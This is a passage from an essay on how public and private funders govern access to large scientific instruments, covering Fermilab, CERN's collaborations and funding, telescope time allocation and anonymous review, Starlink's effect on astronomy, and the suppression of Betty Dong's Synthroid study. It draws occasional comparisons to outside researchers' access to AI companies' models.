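The government built Lederman's laboratory in Illinois, and it became Fermilab. Its first director, Robert Wilson, tried to make it what he called a "User's Paradise". According to Wilson and Kolb's *Building Fermilab*, he avoided setting up research empires under powerful in-house physicists and expected Fermilab's own staff to do about a quarter of the experimental work. In 1968 the users formed an organisation that reported to the consortium of universities that ran the laboratory, so its complaints went to the director's superiors.

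A Physics Advisory Committee advised on which experiments to accept. Wilson appointed three members each from the East Coast, the Midwest and the far West. Each trio had one physicist who used electronic counters, one who used bubble chambers (tanks of liquid in which particles leave visible tracks) and one theorist. They served staggered three-year terms, and Wilson was careful to follow the committee's and the users' recommendations for replacements. He thought it all "outrageously bureaucratic" but could see no other way to be fair. He also tried letting any reputable physicist set up a small experiment in a vacant corner without asking anybody, but soon gave up.

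As director, Wilson kept a good deal of power. Many users wanted to start work as soon as the accelerator reached its design energy of 200 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of energy). Wilson preferred to push on to higher energies, which he admits did not make him popular. Still, outsiders did a great deal of physics. By July 1978 Fermilab had approved about 300 experiments and completed some 250 of them, according to an article by Wilson that Quigg (2019) reproduces in his slides for a talk on Lederman.

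The same slides include a 1982 report on a policy statement by the International Committee for Future Accelerators. The world's laboratory managements had acknowledged this policy, which opens accelerators to users from every country and makes scientific merit and technical competence the only criteria for choosing proposals. A physicist can therefore ask to use a machine that their country did not help pay for.

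### Free if you publish

Companies also want to use public machines. A drug firm may need a government X-ray source to work out a molecule's structure, and may not want competitors to see the result. The US Department of Energy, which owns Fermilab and many other user facilities, handles this through its prices.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), an order the department approved in August, sets the current rule. Researchers doing non-proprietary work can use a facility for free, though it may bill them for extra costs that their project causes. Those doing proprietary work pay the full cost. In return, with limited exceptions, they can keep their data private and retain the rights to any inventions, according to the department's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*.

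The rule lets companies use the facilities without using public money for research they keep secret. It also seems to leave plenty of room for academics. At the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience facility in Berkeley, nearly all user projects are non-proprietary, and users can publish everything they find.

Even classified research counts as non-proprietary if the researchers can publish it in a classified venue, where only people with a security clearance can read it. Facilities that belong to the department's nuclear weapons agency are an exception and charge their users for costs. Researchers must be free to publish but don't have to, so a team that finds nothing interesting may never publish its results.

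This rule would be hard to apply to a company's AI model. The Department of Energy can afford to offer free access because taxpayers have already paid for the machine, and they paid for it to get published results. A company that gave free access to everyone who promised to publish would be paying for research by its own critics. It might do so anyway, for the sake of its reputation or because a law required it.

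### How physicists check results from a single collider

Scientists normally check a surprising result by repeating the experiment with different equipment. Since nobody can build a second LHC, CERN has two detectors on the same ring, ATLAS and CMS, which use different magnets and different methods of tracking particles. Each has its own software and roughly 3,000 scientific authors, and the two compete to be first. In July 2012, both collaborations announced that they had separately discovered the Higgs boson, at about the same mass.

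Inside each collaboration, physicists also try to guard against wishful thinking. In a blind analysis, they decide how to select and count collisions before they look at the part of the data where a new particle might appear. If they are measuring a quantity, the software can hide the answer by adding a secret number to it until they have finished. People tend to look for mistakes only until a result looks right, which they can't do if the result is hidden.

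Next, a small board of members who did not do the analysis reviews it, often for months. The draft then goes to the entire collaboration, and any member can object. The paper goes to a journal only after this internal review, and the journal's two or three referees are unlikely to be as thorough.

Outsiders have to wait for the data. In 2020 the LHC's main collaborations agreed to release research-quality data, starting about five years after collecting them. The delay rewards the people who spent decades building the detectors. CMS had begun releasing data in 2014, and ATLAS made its first such release in 2024. These releases have allowed some independent work. In 2017 a group outside CMS, led by the MIT theorist Jesse Thaler, published a study of particle jets using CMS data. But the files are hard to use without a member's experience, and five years is a long time to wait if a result looks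 suspicious.

Comparing results from ATLAS and CMS cannot catch every error, because the two experiments share a beam, rely on much of the same theory and simulate their detectors with the same underlying software. A mistake in any of these could affect both experiments' results.

### The particle that went away

In December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations both reported more photon pairs than expected with a combined mass of around 750 GeV. The extra pairs could have come from a new particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson, that no accepted theory predicted.

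Physicists measure such surprises in standard deviations, or sigma. By convention they claim a discovery at five sigma, a level that random fluctuations would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. ATLAS had 3.6 sigma, which meant a chance of about one in 6,000 of a random bump that large at that particular mass. Because ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses, the chance of such a bump somewhere in the range was higher, about one in 44, or 2 sigma. CMS had 2.6 sigma at 760 GeV, a chance of about one in 200, which rose to about one in nine after the same correction.

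On these numbers a fluke was quite plausible, and both collaborations said so. Theorists still wrote around 500 papers about the possible particle in eight months. They had some reason to take it seriously, because once ATLAS had pointed to 750 GeV, CMS's result at that mass no longer had to be discounted for all the other masses where a fluke could have appeared. One in 200 was therefore arguably the fairer figure for CMS.

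More data from the LHC settled the matter. By August 2016 each collaboration had new data amounting to about four times the original sample. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a particle that had produced 3.6 sigma in ATLAS should now have produced about seven, if the first estimate of its strength was right. Neither detector saw anything unusual near 750 GeV in the new data.

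CERN and its physicists had a lot to gain from this particle. It would have been the biggest surprise in particle physics for decades and a strong argument for building another collider, and thousands of members of ATLAS and CMS would have shared the credit. They still published the disappointing result within months of getting the data. It helped that each collaboration knew the other was about to report on the same question.

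### The W boson that weighed too much

The second example, the mass of the W boson, is less clear-cut. The W boson carries the weak nuclear force, and the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, predicts its mass from other measurements. A clear mismatch between the predicted and measured mass would mean the theory is incomplete. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration, which had run a detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, published the most precise measurement up to then, based on about four million W bosons. CMS published its own measurement in September 2024. Masses are in MeV, or thousandths of a GeV.

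| | W boson mass (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction used by CDF | 80,357 | 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CDF's value is 76.5 MeV above the prediction. The combined uncertainty is about 11.2 MeV (the square root of 9.4² + 6²), so the gap is almost seven sigma, well above the usual threshold for a discovery. CMS's value is only about 3 MeV above the prediction.

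CDF and CMS also contradict each other. Their results differ by 73.3 MeV, with a combined uncertainty of about 13.7 MeV, or 5.4 sigma if their errors are independent. That difference is much too large to be chance, so at least one of them probably made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty. The other evidence favours CMS. ATLAS found 80,366.5 MeV, with an uncertainty of 15.9 MeV, and an older result from D0, CDF's rival at the Tevatron, was also well below CDF's.

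As a usual precaution, CDF's physicists worked with a hidden offset of up to 50 MeV in either direction and revealed the true value only at the end. This stopped them from steering towards an answer they liked, but it could not reveal a flaw in how they had calibrated the detector or modelled the collisions. If CDF's result is wrong, nobody has yet shown convincingly why. The Tevatron closed in 2011, so CDF cannot collect more data to find out.

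Rivalry therefore worked, but a measurement of similar precision took more than two years to appear and came from a different accelerator on another continent. If the LHC had also closed in 2011, CDF's measurement might have stood for decades as the best evidence against the Standard Model.

### What physicists gave up

Individual physicists have lost some of their freedom to publish. A member of ATLAS who finds something remarkable in the data cannot publish a paper about it alone, because the collaboration owns the result until approving it. In 2011 somebody leaked an internal note in which a few ATLAS members described a possible sign of the Higgs boson at 115 GeV. The collaboration had not yet reviewed the note, and the signal disappeared under review. The rule looks wise in this case, but it would also apply to a member whose correct result the rest of the collaboration wrongly rejected.

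Members who doubt a result can at least leave their names off the paper, which lets outsiders see that the collaboration disagrees. In 2008 CDF published a paper about puzzling events involving muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. Roughly a third of the collaboration did not sign it because they were not convinced. D0 later looked for the same effect and did not find it.

Whoever pays for an accelerator also has a large influence on which questions physicists can study with it. At Fermilab, the government exerted this influence mostly through the budget. Wilson and Kolb report that in 1966, before construction began, the government cut the planned cost from about $340 million to $250 million. The number of target stations, where experiments would take place, fell from five to three, and the plan lost its large bubble chamber, which many users badly wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission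 later refused to pay about $15 million for a bigger one, and Wilson had to find money for a smaller version elsewhere in his construction budget.

The historian Paul Forman made a more serious charge in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, a 1987 article about American physics between 1940 and 1960. He argued that military money had turned physicists towards the techniques and devices the armed forces wanted, while the physicists still believed they were following their own curiosity. This did not require anyone to falsify results, and it resembles the way companies select which research to support, except that the funder was a government.

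Daniel Kevles, another historian, objected that there was no "true" physics from which the military had diverted anybody. He argued that physicists had always worked on what somebody would support, and that the new money enlarged the field. He has a point, since nobody can observe the physics that would have happened otherwise. But Forman doesn't have to identify a "true" physics to show that the military's needs affected which subjects grew. CERN's ban on military work removes that patron, though its member governments still want prestige and technology for their own reasons.

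Governments can also end a project. In the 1980s American physicists planned the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring in Texas that would have been far more powerful than the LHC. Lederman was one of its main advocates. The estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and about 23 kilometres of tunnel had been dug. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026), Florencia Canelli, who started her doctorate at Fermilab a few years after the cancellation, remembers a "quiet sadness" among the physicists there.

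Congress prevented a generation of physicists from investigating the questions that the machine was for, though it did not suppress a finding. It also made the whole field more dependent on CERN. The historian Michael Riordan writes in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky* (2026) that CERN was then "the only game in town" for physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies. Many Americans moved their research to Geneva. They had that option because a treaty supported CERN, whose budget did not depend on one legislature's yearly vote.

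Politics can still restrict access to CERN despite its treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and later chose not to renew the cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024. Around 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access unless they could move to an institute elsewhere or qualify through another body. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental centre near Moscow, a decision many Ukrainian scientists resented.

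Even if the Council was right, its decision can still be seen as a loss of independence, because scientific merit was supposed to be the only test and the excluded physicists' proposals had not become worse. The war also interrupted journal publication for people who had nothing to do with it. For about a year, the big LHC collaborations sent journals no papers with the usual author lists, because their members could not agree on how to name Russian institutes. They kept posting the papers online, so the science remained public, but younger physicists who needed journal articles for job applications had a harder time.

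### Private money for the next collider

CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring, to succeed the LHC. In December 2025 it announced that private donors had pledged 860 million euros, or about $1 billion, towards the project. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund run by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, so the pledges would bring a small amount of technology money into a field that had mostly done without it.

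The $1bn offered towards the Future Circular Collider is the first private support for one of CERN's flagship machines, though not CERN's first private gift. *Ex-Google CEO pours cash into famous European physics lab* (Li, 2024) reports that Schmidt had already given $48 million for AI tools to analyse LHC data. CERN's own announcement calls the new sums "potential contributions", although the headline *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider* (Banks, 2026) suggests that the money is already in hand.

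CERN's Convention allows the director-general to accept gifts only if their conditions do not conflict with CERN's purposes, so a donor could not, for instance, demand that CERN keep results secret. CERN has also recently set up checks on charitable donations, and its Council looks at the agreements, according to an interview excerpted in Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans*.

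None of these donors is likely to gain or lose money from the properties of the Higgs boson, so there is little reason to fear that they will bias the results. It is more reasonable to worry that they will influence which machine gets built. Riordan thinks CERN needs a cheaper "Plan B", such as putting a new electron–positron collider in the existing LHC tunnel for less than 5 billion euros. A pledge tied to the larger project does not help fund the alternatives and may make them look less attractive.

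But the evidence for such an influence is weak. Particle physicists had been debating the choice since 2024 and had sent in more than 260 written submissions, and their strategy group recommended the larger collider in the same month as the pledges. In May 2026, CERN (2026) announced that the Council had made the larger collider its preferred option. Costas Fountas, the Council's president, writes in *Regrouping for success* (2026) that the vote was unanimous and the debate was about the science. He adds that some governments wanted an analysis of other options to help them approve the project, but the Council declined to have alternatives developed in parallel.

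The donors would also be minor funders. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost at about $19 billion, of which the pledges would cover roughly 5%. Banks reports that CERN expects at least two-thirds of the money to come from its member states, which have until 2028 to decide. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still predicted difficult negotiations.

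## How astronomers get time on public and private telescopes

Rich people have paid for telescopes for centuries, whereas private money is new at CERN. Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade's End* recounts that Galileo had patrons and first tried to name four of Jupiter's moons after them. Andrew Carnegie's fortune paid for the observatory on Mount Wilson in California, where Edwin Hubble made the measurements that showed the universe is expanding. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 200-inch (5-metre) telescope on Palomar Mountain, also in California. After the Second World War, governments took over most of the funding.

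Hardly any of these donors could gain or lose from what the astronomers found, because businesses such as steel don't depend on astronomical findings. This helps explain why astronomers could publish what they liked. But it did not make donors or their observatories share the telescopes, and lack of access was the more pressing problem for most American astronomers.

A donor can also have a stake that isn't financial. Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian, founded his own observatory in Arizona in 1894 and became famous for arguing that intelligent beings had dug canals on Mars. His assistant Andrew Douglass looked at artificial planets from a distance, saw lines on them that were not there, and began to doubt the canals. Lowell dismissed him in 1901, after Douglass had criticised his methods in a private letter. But astronomers could still correct Lowell, because he had no power over observatories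 that other people paid for. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi, using a bigger telescope at one of these observatories, near Paris, saw irregular patches where Lowell had drawn straight lines.

### Haves and have-nots

In the 1950s the best telescopes in the world were in California, and access to them depended largely on where an astronomer worked. Mount Wilson, Palomar and the University of California's Lick Observatory gave most of their nights to their own staff and kept a few for visitors. They could also exclude people for reasons unrelated to science. Mount Wilson did not officially let women observe, so when Margaret Burbidge worked there in the mid-1950s, her husband Geoffrey, a theorist, applied for telescope time and she went along as his assistant.

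Astronomers without such access met in Flagstaff, Arizona, and pressed for a federal observatory that would give time to anyone with a good enough idea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Got glass?*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research, agreed, and construction began in 1958 on Kitt Peak, also in Arizona. Anyone could apply, and reviewers chose the best proposals. A letter in Physics Today's *National observatories contention continues* suggests that the funding history might have been different if the western observatories had been more welcoming.

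The historian Patrick McCray's book *Giant Telescopes* (2004) describes the long quarrel that followed. *The Contentious Role of a National Observatory* (McCray, 2003) gives a shorter account through two former classmates. Jesse Greenstein ran astronomy at Caltech, which operated Palomar jointly with the Carnegie Institution. He thought big telescopes should go to the people who had already shown they could use them, and in a 1963 letter he favoured "the benevolent dictatorship of the elite". Leo Goldberg had worked at Michigan and Harvard, which had no large telescopes of their own. He had helped set up Kitt Peak and hoped it would become the most important observatory in the world.

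Goldberg became Kitt Peak's director in 1971 and encouraged plans for a telescope 25 metres across, with 25 times Palomar's light-collecting area. In 1974 Greenstein became chair of AURA, the consortium of universities that managed the observatory, making him Goldberg's superior. Greenstein told Kitt Peak's head of engineering that the telescope would not be built. AURA's board also declined to keep Goldberg on past the age of 65. When the board drafted a mission statement for the national observatories, one of Greenstein's Caltech colleagues called the draft "evil", and the final version promised that the national observatories would not dominate the private ones. In effect, the leading private astronomers had helped to keep their public competitor small. A public AI laboratory with company executives on its board could easily be held back in the same way.

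A private gift then damaged the public project. By the early 1980s the planned 25-metre telescope had shrunk to 15 metres, and the national observatory was to build it with two universities. In 1984 the Keck Foundation gave Caltech $70 million towards a 10-metre telescope in Hawaii, and Greenstein told the *New York Times* that it would see far beyond what the Hubble Space Telescope could. Edward Boland, the congressman whose committee approved NSF's budget, was furious. Congress had already spent $1.175 billion on Hubble, which had not yet launched. According to McCray, nobody from NSF then dared to ask Boland to fund the 15-metre telescope, and AURA abandoned it within two years. The project had already been struggling for support, so the gift was probably not the only cause. But although the Keck Foundation had no stake in any finding, its gift still affected which telescopes other astronomers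 could use.

By 2001 private institutions controlled more than 75% of the light-collecting area available to American astronomers. McCray (2013) acknowledges that dividing astronomers into users of private and public telescopes oversimplifies the situation, since Caltech researchers use the national radio telescopes and outsiders sometimes win time at Keck.

### How public money bought private nights

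In 2002, NSF started the Telescope System Instrumentation Program, which paid for new instruments at private observatories in exchange for observing time for outside astronomers. The observatories had a reason to take part because they often found it easier to raise money for a telescope than for the cameras and spectrographs it needed afterwards.

In the first awards, NSF gave Keck $3.89 million for instruments, and Keck owed outside astronomers nights worth half that sum. Physics Today's *Keck Doors Opened* (2002) gives the agreed value of a night as $47,400, so Keck owed 41 nights over about two years, a little under 3% of the nights on its two telescopes. NSF paid about $95,000 per night, twice the agreed value, although the visitors could also benefit from the new instruments.

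The national observatory's committee, not Keck, ranked the visitors' proposals, as it did for time on its own telescopes. NOAO's *Telescope System Instrumentation Program FY11 Program Announcement and Proposal Solicitation* kept this rule when the programme later began to pay for operations as well. A government could try something similar with AI by giving a developer money or computing power in return for access, which an independent panel would allocate. This deal would be harder to reach because, unlike Keck, the developer would have a stake in what the researchers found.

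### How a committee chooses

Public space telescopes have no staff with a right to most of the time, so nearly everyone has to compete. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which AURA runs, organises the competition for both Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, describe how it allocated Webb's time for the year that began in July 2026:

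1. Astronomers had until mid-October 2025 to submit proposals. They sent in 2,930, leaving out their names and any hint of who they were.
2. The institute disqualified 75 for breaking the rules on length, format or anonymity, among other things.
3. It sorted the rest by subject and size. Requests for up to 20 hours went to 322 outside reviewers, who graded them separately without meeting.
4. Requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 panels with 191 members. The members first graded proposals on their own, then met online for four days to discuss and regrade roughly the top third.
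5. Two executive committees met in person to consider the largest requests.
6. Each panel started with a number of hours in proportion to what its applicants had asked for, and ranked enough proposals to fill twice that number.
7. The institute's director made the final selection, and staff then checked whether the telescope could carry out each plan.

The sixth step gives ordinary astronomers some say over the whole programme. If more of them ask to study exoplanets, the exoplanet panel starts with more hours, and no official has to decide in advance how many the subject deserves. Baldi's "AI telescope" would also need a procedure for dividing its resources among subjects.

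The reviewers still rejected most proposals, accepting only 254, or 8.9%. Observers had asked for almost 100,000 hours and got about 8,000. For the next round, whose deadline was 1 October 2026, the institute received 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, 18 times the 7,700 available, according to STScI's news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. Competition for Hubble is less intense. Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, reports that astronomers requested 20,487 orbits (of about an hour and a half each) that spring, about 7.5 times the number available. In the previous round, 19% of Hubble proposals succeeded, according to Reid, Watkins and López-Morales (2025) in *Hubble Cycle 33 Science Highlights*.

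With odds like these, committees may well prefer safe projects, and a scientist whose colleagues think an idea is worthless may get no time at all. This happened to Halton Arp, a staff astronomer at the observatories that ran Mount Wilson and Palomar. He believed that many quasars were much closer than their redshifts implied, which would have undermined the standard evidence for an expanding universe. In the early 1980s the committee stopped giving him time for this work, and he moved to Germany. Arp was almost certainly wrong, but the committee's members were also his scientific opponents, and an astronomer with a correct but equally unpopular idea would have had the same problem.

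One protection is to let someone award some telescope time without the committee's approval. Hubble's director controls a small share of its time, and in December 1995 Robert Williams used some of it to point the telescope for ten days at a patch of sky that looked almost empty. Several respected astronomers had told him he would see very little. The image, called the Hubble Deep Field, showed around 3,000 galaxies and became one of the most influential in astronomy.

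### Hiding the names

Even a committee with no commercial interests can favour the wrong people. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that Hubble proposals led by men did better than those led by women in all 11 rounds studied. Chance could explain the gap in any single year, but not the same result in every round.

STScI first tried partly concealing applicants' identities. It took the lead investigator's name off the proposal's front page, then replaced first names with initials, then listed the team alphabetically. Reid (2020), in *HST TAC*, says none of these changes had a significant effect.

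In 2017 the institute asked Stefanie Johnson, who studies bias in organisations, and her student Jessica Kirk to observe the panels. They found no sign of gender bias in the grades reviewers gave before meeting. The gender gap appeared after the meetings, where about half of the discussions focused on the applicants as well as the project. This suggested that reviewers should not know who the applicants were.

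Hubble's dual-anonymous review system began in 2018. Proposers had to describe their earlier work as if somebody else had done it. Each panel included a "leveler", a Space Telescope Science Institute staff member who could stop a discussion if it strayed from the science to the scientists. Only after ranking the proposals could a panel open a separate document about each team's expertise. It could then flag a team that seemed unable to do the work, but it could not promote another proposal in its place. Strolger and Natarajan (2019), who helped design and run the first round, report in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* that most panels chose not to look at the expertise documents.

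The first two columns of figures below show the share of proposals that succeeded. The 2001–12 figures come from Berkowitz (2021), *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, and the rest from Reid, *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*.

| Round | Led by women | Led by men | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–12, all proposals | 18.6% | 23.5% | Visible |
| 2017, medium and large proposals | 13% | 24% | Listed alphabetically |
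| 2018, mostly medium and large proposals | 8.7% | 8.0% | Hidden |

Success rates fell for everyone in 2018 because far more people applied for large amounts of time. Women had a slightly higher success rate than men that year, but this means very little, since they led 12 of the 40 winning proposals and the rates would have been equal had they led 11. The longer record is more informative, and Reid puts the average gap between men's and women's success rates at five percentage points over the rounds before the change and one point over the first three rounds after it.

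Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 applications and also found that the gap narrowed, mainly because women did better. But their paper is weaker evidence for full anonymity than it first appears, because they counted years of partial anonymity as part of the "after" period, and only one of their five later rounds hid the names completely.

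Newcomers seem to have gained more than women did. First-time leaders led about 5% of successful proposals in the decade before the change and about 30% in the three rounds after it. Part of this increase may be due to a change in whom teams list as leader. Donahue, in *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review*, notes that a team may once have listed its most famous member first to improve its chances, which no longer helps. The same slides show that women who had earned their PhDs before 2000 did no better than before, although there were few of them. Other observatories, including Webb and ALMA, a large array of radio telescopes in Chile, found the results persuasive enough to make the same change.

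An AI company that gives early access to researchers it already knows may be making the same mistake as the old Hubble panels, even if it isn't trying to avoid criticism. Anonymous review would help with that, but it wouldn't stop a company from rejecting a proposal because of what the study might find.

### Who keeps the data

Astronomers who win time usually get exclusive use of the data at first, normally for a year on Webb and six months on Hubble. The data then go into a public archive, where anybody can download them without giving a reason. The largest programmes often have no exclusive period, and observations of this kind make up 28% of Webb's hours in the current cycle, according to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz.

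The wait serves the same purpose as the longer one for the LHC's data. Without it, a well-staffed group could download the data and publish before a professor with a heavy teaching load had finished checking them. Rushing to publish also leads to mistakes. In July 2022 Webb released some of its first images to everyone at once, and within weeks astronomers were posting papers about extremely distant galaxies. One candidate seemed to date from about 240 million years after the Big Bang, but measurements of its spectrum the next year put it at more than a billion years after. The public data also let other teams find the error quickly.

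Papers that use archived Hubble data, wholly or in part, now outnumber those by the teams that won the original telescope time. The archive lets astronomers who have never had a proposal accepted do research with Hubble data and check the work of those who have. Private observatories have also moved toward public archives, and Keck now has one that NASA helps fund.

The archive rule goes further than the free-use rule at American accelerators, because most astronomers using Webb or Hubble must eventually hand over their data even if they publish nothing. Few AI developers accept a similar rule for their records of how people use their models.

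### A new round of private giants

In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, announced a space telescope called Lazuli and three observatories on the ground. Lazuli will have a 3-metre mirror, larger than Hubble's, and could launch as early as 2029. Scientific American reports a rumoured price of hundreds of millions of dollars. One of the ground projects, the Argus Array, will observe the whole northern night sky at once. Its other funder is the financier Alex Gerko, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Developing the world's largest sky-survey telescope* (2026). The Schmidts' fund has also pledged money for CERN's next collider.

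The terms for Lazuli, a space telescope funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, are much more generous than Palomar's were. Astronomy's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* (2026) reports that Lazuli will reserve no time for particular institutions or nationalities. *The Lazuli Space Observatory* (2026), a paper on using it to study short-lived events, says peer reviewers will select most of the observations after open calls for proposals. The national observatories have made this kind of open access the normal way to run a large telescope, and donors now seem to follow it without being paid to.

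Donors still choose what to build. *The Lazuli Space Observatory* (Roy, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the design, explains that the project accepts more technical risk than a government would in order to launch within three to five years. The project favours the study of exploding stars, planets around other stars and the expansion of the universe. These subjects fit the priorities that American astronomers set in their last ten-year survey, so the funder has not diverted the field from them. Even so, the historian Jordan Bimm told *Scientific American* that the source of money "dictates what we learn".

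Some astronomers also worry that politicians will use the gift as a reason to cut public budgets. Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, says the organization isn't trying to replace NSF or NASA. The Keck Foundation wasn't trying to end a national telescope project either, so a donor's intentions are a poor guide to what Congress will do.

The old rivalry between private observatories has left American astronomers with less time on the next generation of telescopes. One group, which includes Carnegie, wants to finish the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile. Another, led by Caltech and the University of California, wants to build the Thirty Meter Telescope, preferably in Hawaii, where Native Hawaiian protesters have blocked construction on a mountain they consider sacred. ArcaMax's *America's 'big glass' dominance*, a 2024 opinion article, puts the costs at $2.5 billion and $3.9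 billion. Neither group could raise enough privately, so both asked NSF for help and offered astronomers across the country at least a quarter of the nights in return, a much larger version of the Keck exchange.

Many astronomers hoped that NSF would support both the Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope. In February 2024 its governing board gave the agency until May to decide how to choose between them, as *The National Science Foundation takes a step (just one)* (2024) reports. In June 2025 NSF moved the Giant Magellan Telescope, but not the Thirty Meter Telescope, into its final design phase, without committing to pay for construction. European governments had long since agreed on one telescope, 39 metres across, which is now under construction in Chile. It is run by a treaty organisation similar to CERN, and European astronomers will compete for time on it.

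### When a company has a stake

Satellite companies, unlike Carnegie and Rockefeller, have a commercial reason to prefer one answer to another. In May 2019 SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, a network that sells internet access from orbit. They were much brighter than astronomers had expected. A sunlit satellite leaves a streak across the image when it crosses a telescope's view, and a large network can leave many. Satellites can also drown out faint radio signals. Darkening the satellites costs the company money and may make them work less well.

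No international treaty limits how bright a satellite may be, so astronomers had to ask operators for help. SpaceX was fairly cooperative. It tried a dark coating, which made the satellite run hot, and then a sunshade, which interfered with the lasers that connect the satellites. Later models have a film that reflects more sunlight away from Earth.

In January 2023 NSF announced an agreement with SpaceX about the second generation of Starlink. The company said it would work towards making the satellites no brighter than seventh magnitude, slightly too faint to see with the naked eye. The sensitive camera of the new Rubin Observatory in Chile can cope with streaks of roughly this brightness or fainter. SpaceX also agreed to keep the satellites in fairly low orbits, publish their positions and protect some radio observatories from their transmissions. The Federal Communications Commission,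 which licenses American satellites, had required SpaceX to seek such an agreement, but SpaceX would not automatically lose its licence if it missed the brightness target.

Anthony Mallama and Richard Cole, who measure satellite brightness, reported in 2025 that most large satellite constellations, including Starlink, were still brighter than the limits the International Astronomical Union recommends.

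Satellites can also leave streaks in images from space telescopes, since many satellites orbit above them. In a December 2025 paper in *Nature*, Alejandro Borlaff, Pamela Marcum and Steve Howell of NASA's Ames Research Center simulated how images from four telescopes in low orbit would look if companies and governments launched all of the roughly 560,000 satellites they had proposed. About 40% of Hubble's images would contain at least one streak. So would over 96% of images from each of the other three telescopes, which see much more of the sky at once. An average image from Xuntian, a planned Chinese telescope, would have about 92 streaks.

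This is close to a worst case, because many proposed satellites never reach orbit. One streak doesn't ruin a whole image, since astronomers can discard the affected pixels and use the rest, but that is much harder with 92 streaks. Satellites crossed only 2.7% of Hubble's individual exposures between 2002 and 2021, according to earlier work on the telescope's archive.

The authors published even though their employer depends on SpaceX to carry its astronauts. Astronomers can usually do this because the company does not control their evidence. Anyone with a decent telescope can measure how bright a Starlink satellite is, and the American military tracks its orbit. Nobody outside an AI company can observe its closed models as freely.

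Astronomers have had little power over the outcome, despite their good evidence. In January 2026 the FCC allowed SpaceX to launch another 7,500 second-generation satellites, for a total of 15,000. SpaceX also said that month that it would lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres during the year. It said this would reduce the risk of collisions, though lower satellites also cross fewer images from space telescopes above them. By the end of the month, it had also asked the FCC to let it launch up to a million more satellites as orbital data centres. That is nearly twice as many as the *Nature* forecast assumed for the whole world.

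## What drug company funding does to trial results

Academics who test drugs often have less control over their evidence than astronomers who measure Starlink satellites. The company that makes the drug may design the trial, hold the data and have some say over what the academics publish, and its sales may depend on the result.

Researchers in medicine have also studied the effects of such funding for decades. Different people often test the same drug in much the same way, so researchers can compare the trials its maker paid for with the others. These comparisons show how much results shift on average. Two disputes from the 1990s show what a company can do about a single result it dislikes.

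### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, the maker of Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its makers' claim that other versions were not equivalent. Dong seemed a good person to prove this claim because in 1986 she had published a letter reporting that the hormone content of such products varied widely and recommending two brands, one of them Synthroid.

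*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that both sides expected Synthroid to prove better than its competitors. Patients took Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for at least six weeks, and the main investigators did not know who was taking what. Company staff inspected the work about three times a year. By the end of 1990, Dong had found that all four products were equivalent. She and her colleagues calculated that replacing Synthroid with the others might save $356 million a year.

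Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed flaws and complained to the university's chancellor, but two university investigations found only very minor problems. *JAMA* sent the paper to five reviewers, some of whom turned out to be Boots consultants, and accepted it in November 1994. Dong withdrew it in January 1995, less than two weeks before the publication date.

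Dong's 1988 contract barred her from publishing her data without the company's written consent. The University of California forbids such clauses, but it did not require a central check of these contracts until 1993, and Dong had assumed the wording was routine. One university lawyer told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but another later advised her to withdraw the paper because the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

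Boots's drug business was up for sale at the time, and in March 1995 the chemical company BASF bought it for $1.4 billion. That summer, company employees published Dong's data without crediting her team, in an analysis that reached the opposite conclusion. One of them was an associate editor of the journal that published it.

The company allowed publication only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the company's claims for Synthroid were misleading. *JAMA* published Dong's paper in April 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost of the delay to American consumers at more than $2 billion. That is roughly the yearly saving multiplied by the six years since the study ended, so it seems to assume that everyone would have switched at once.

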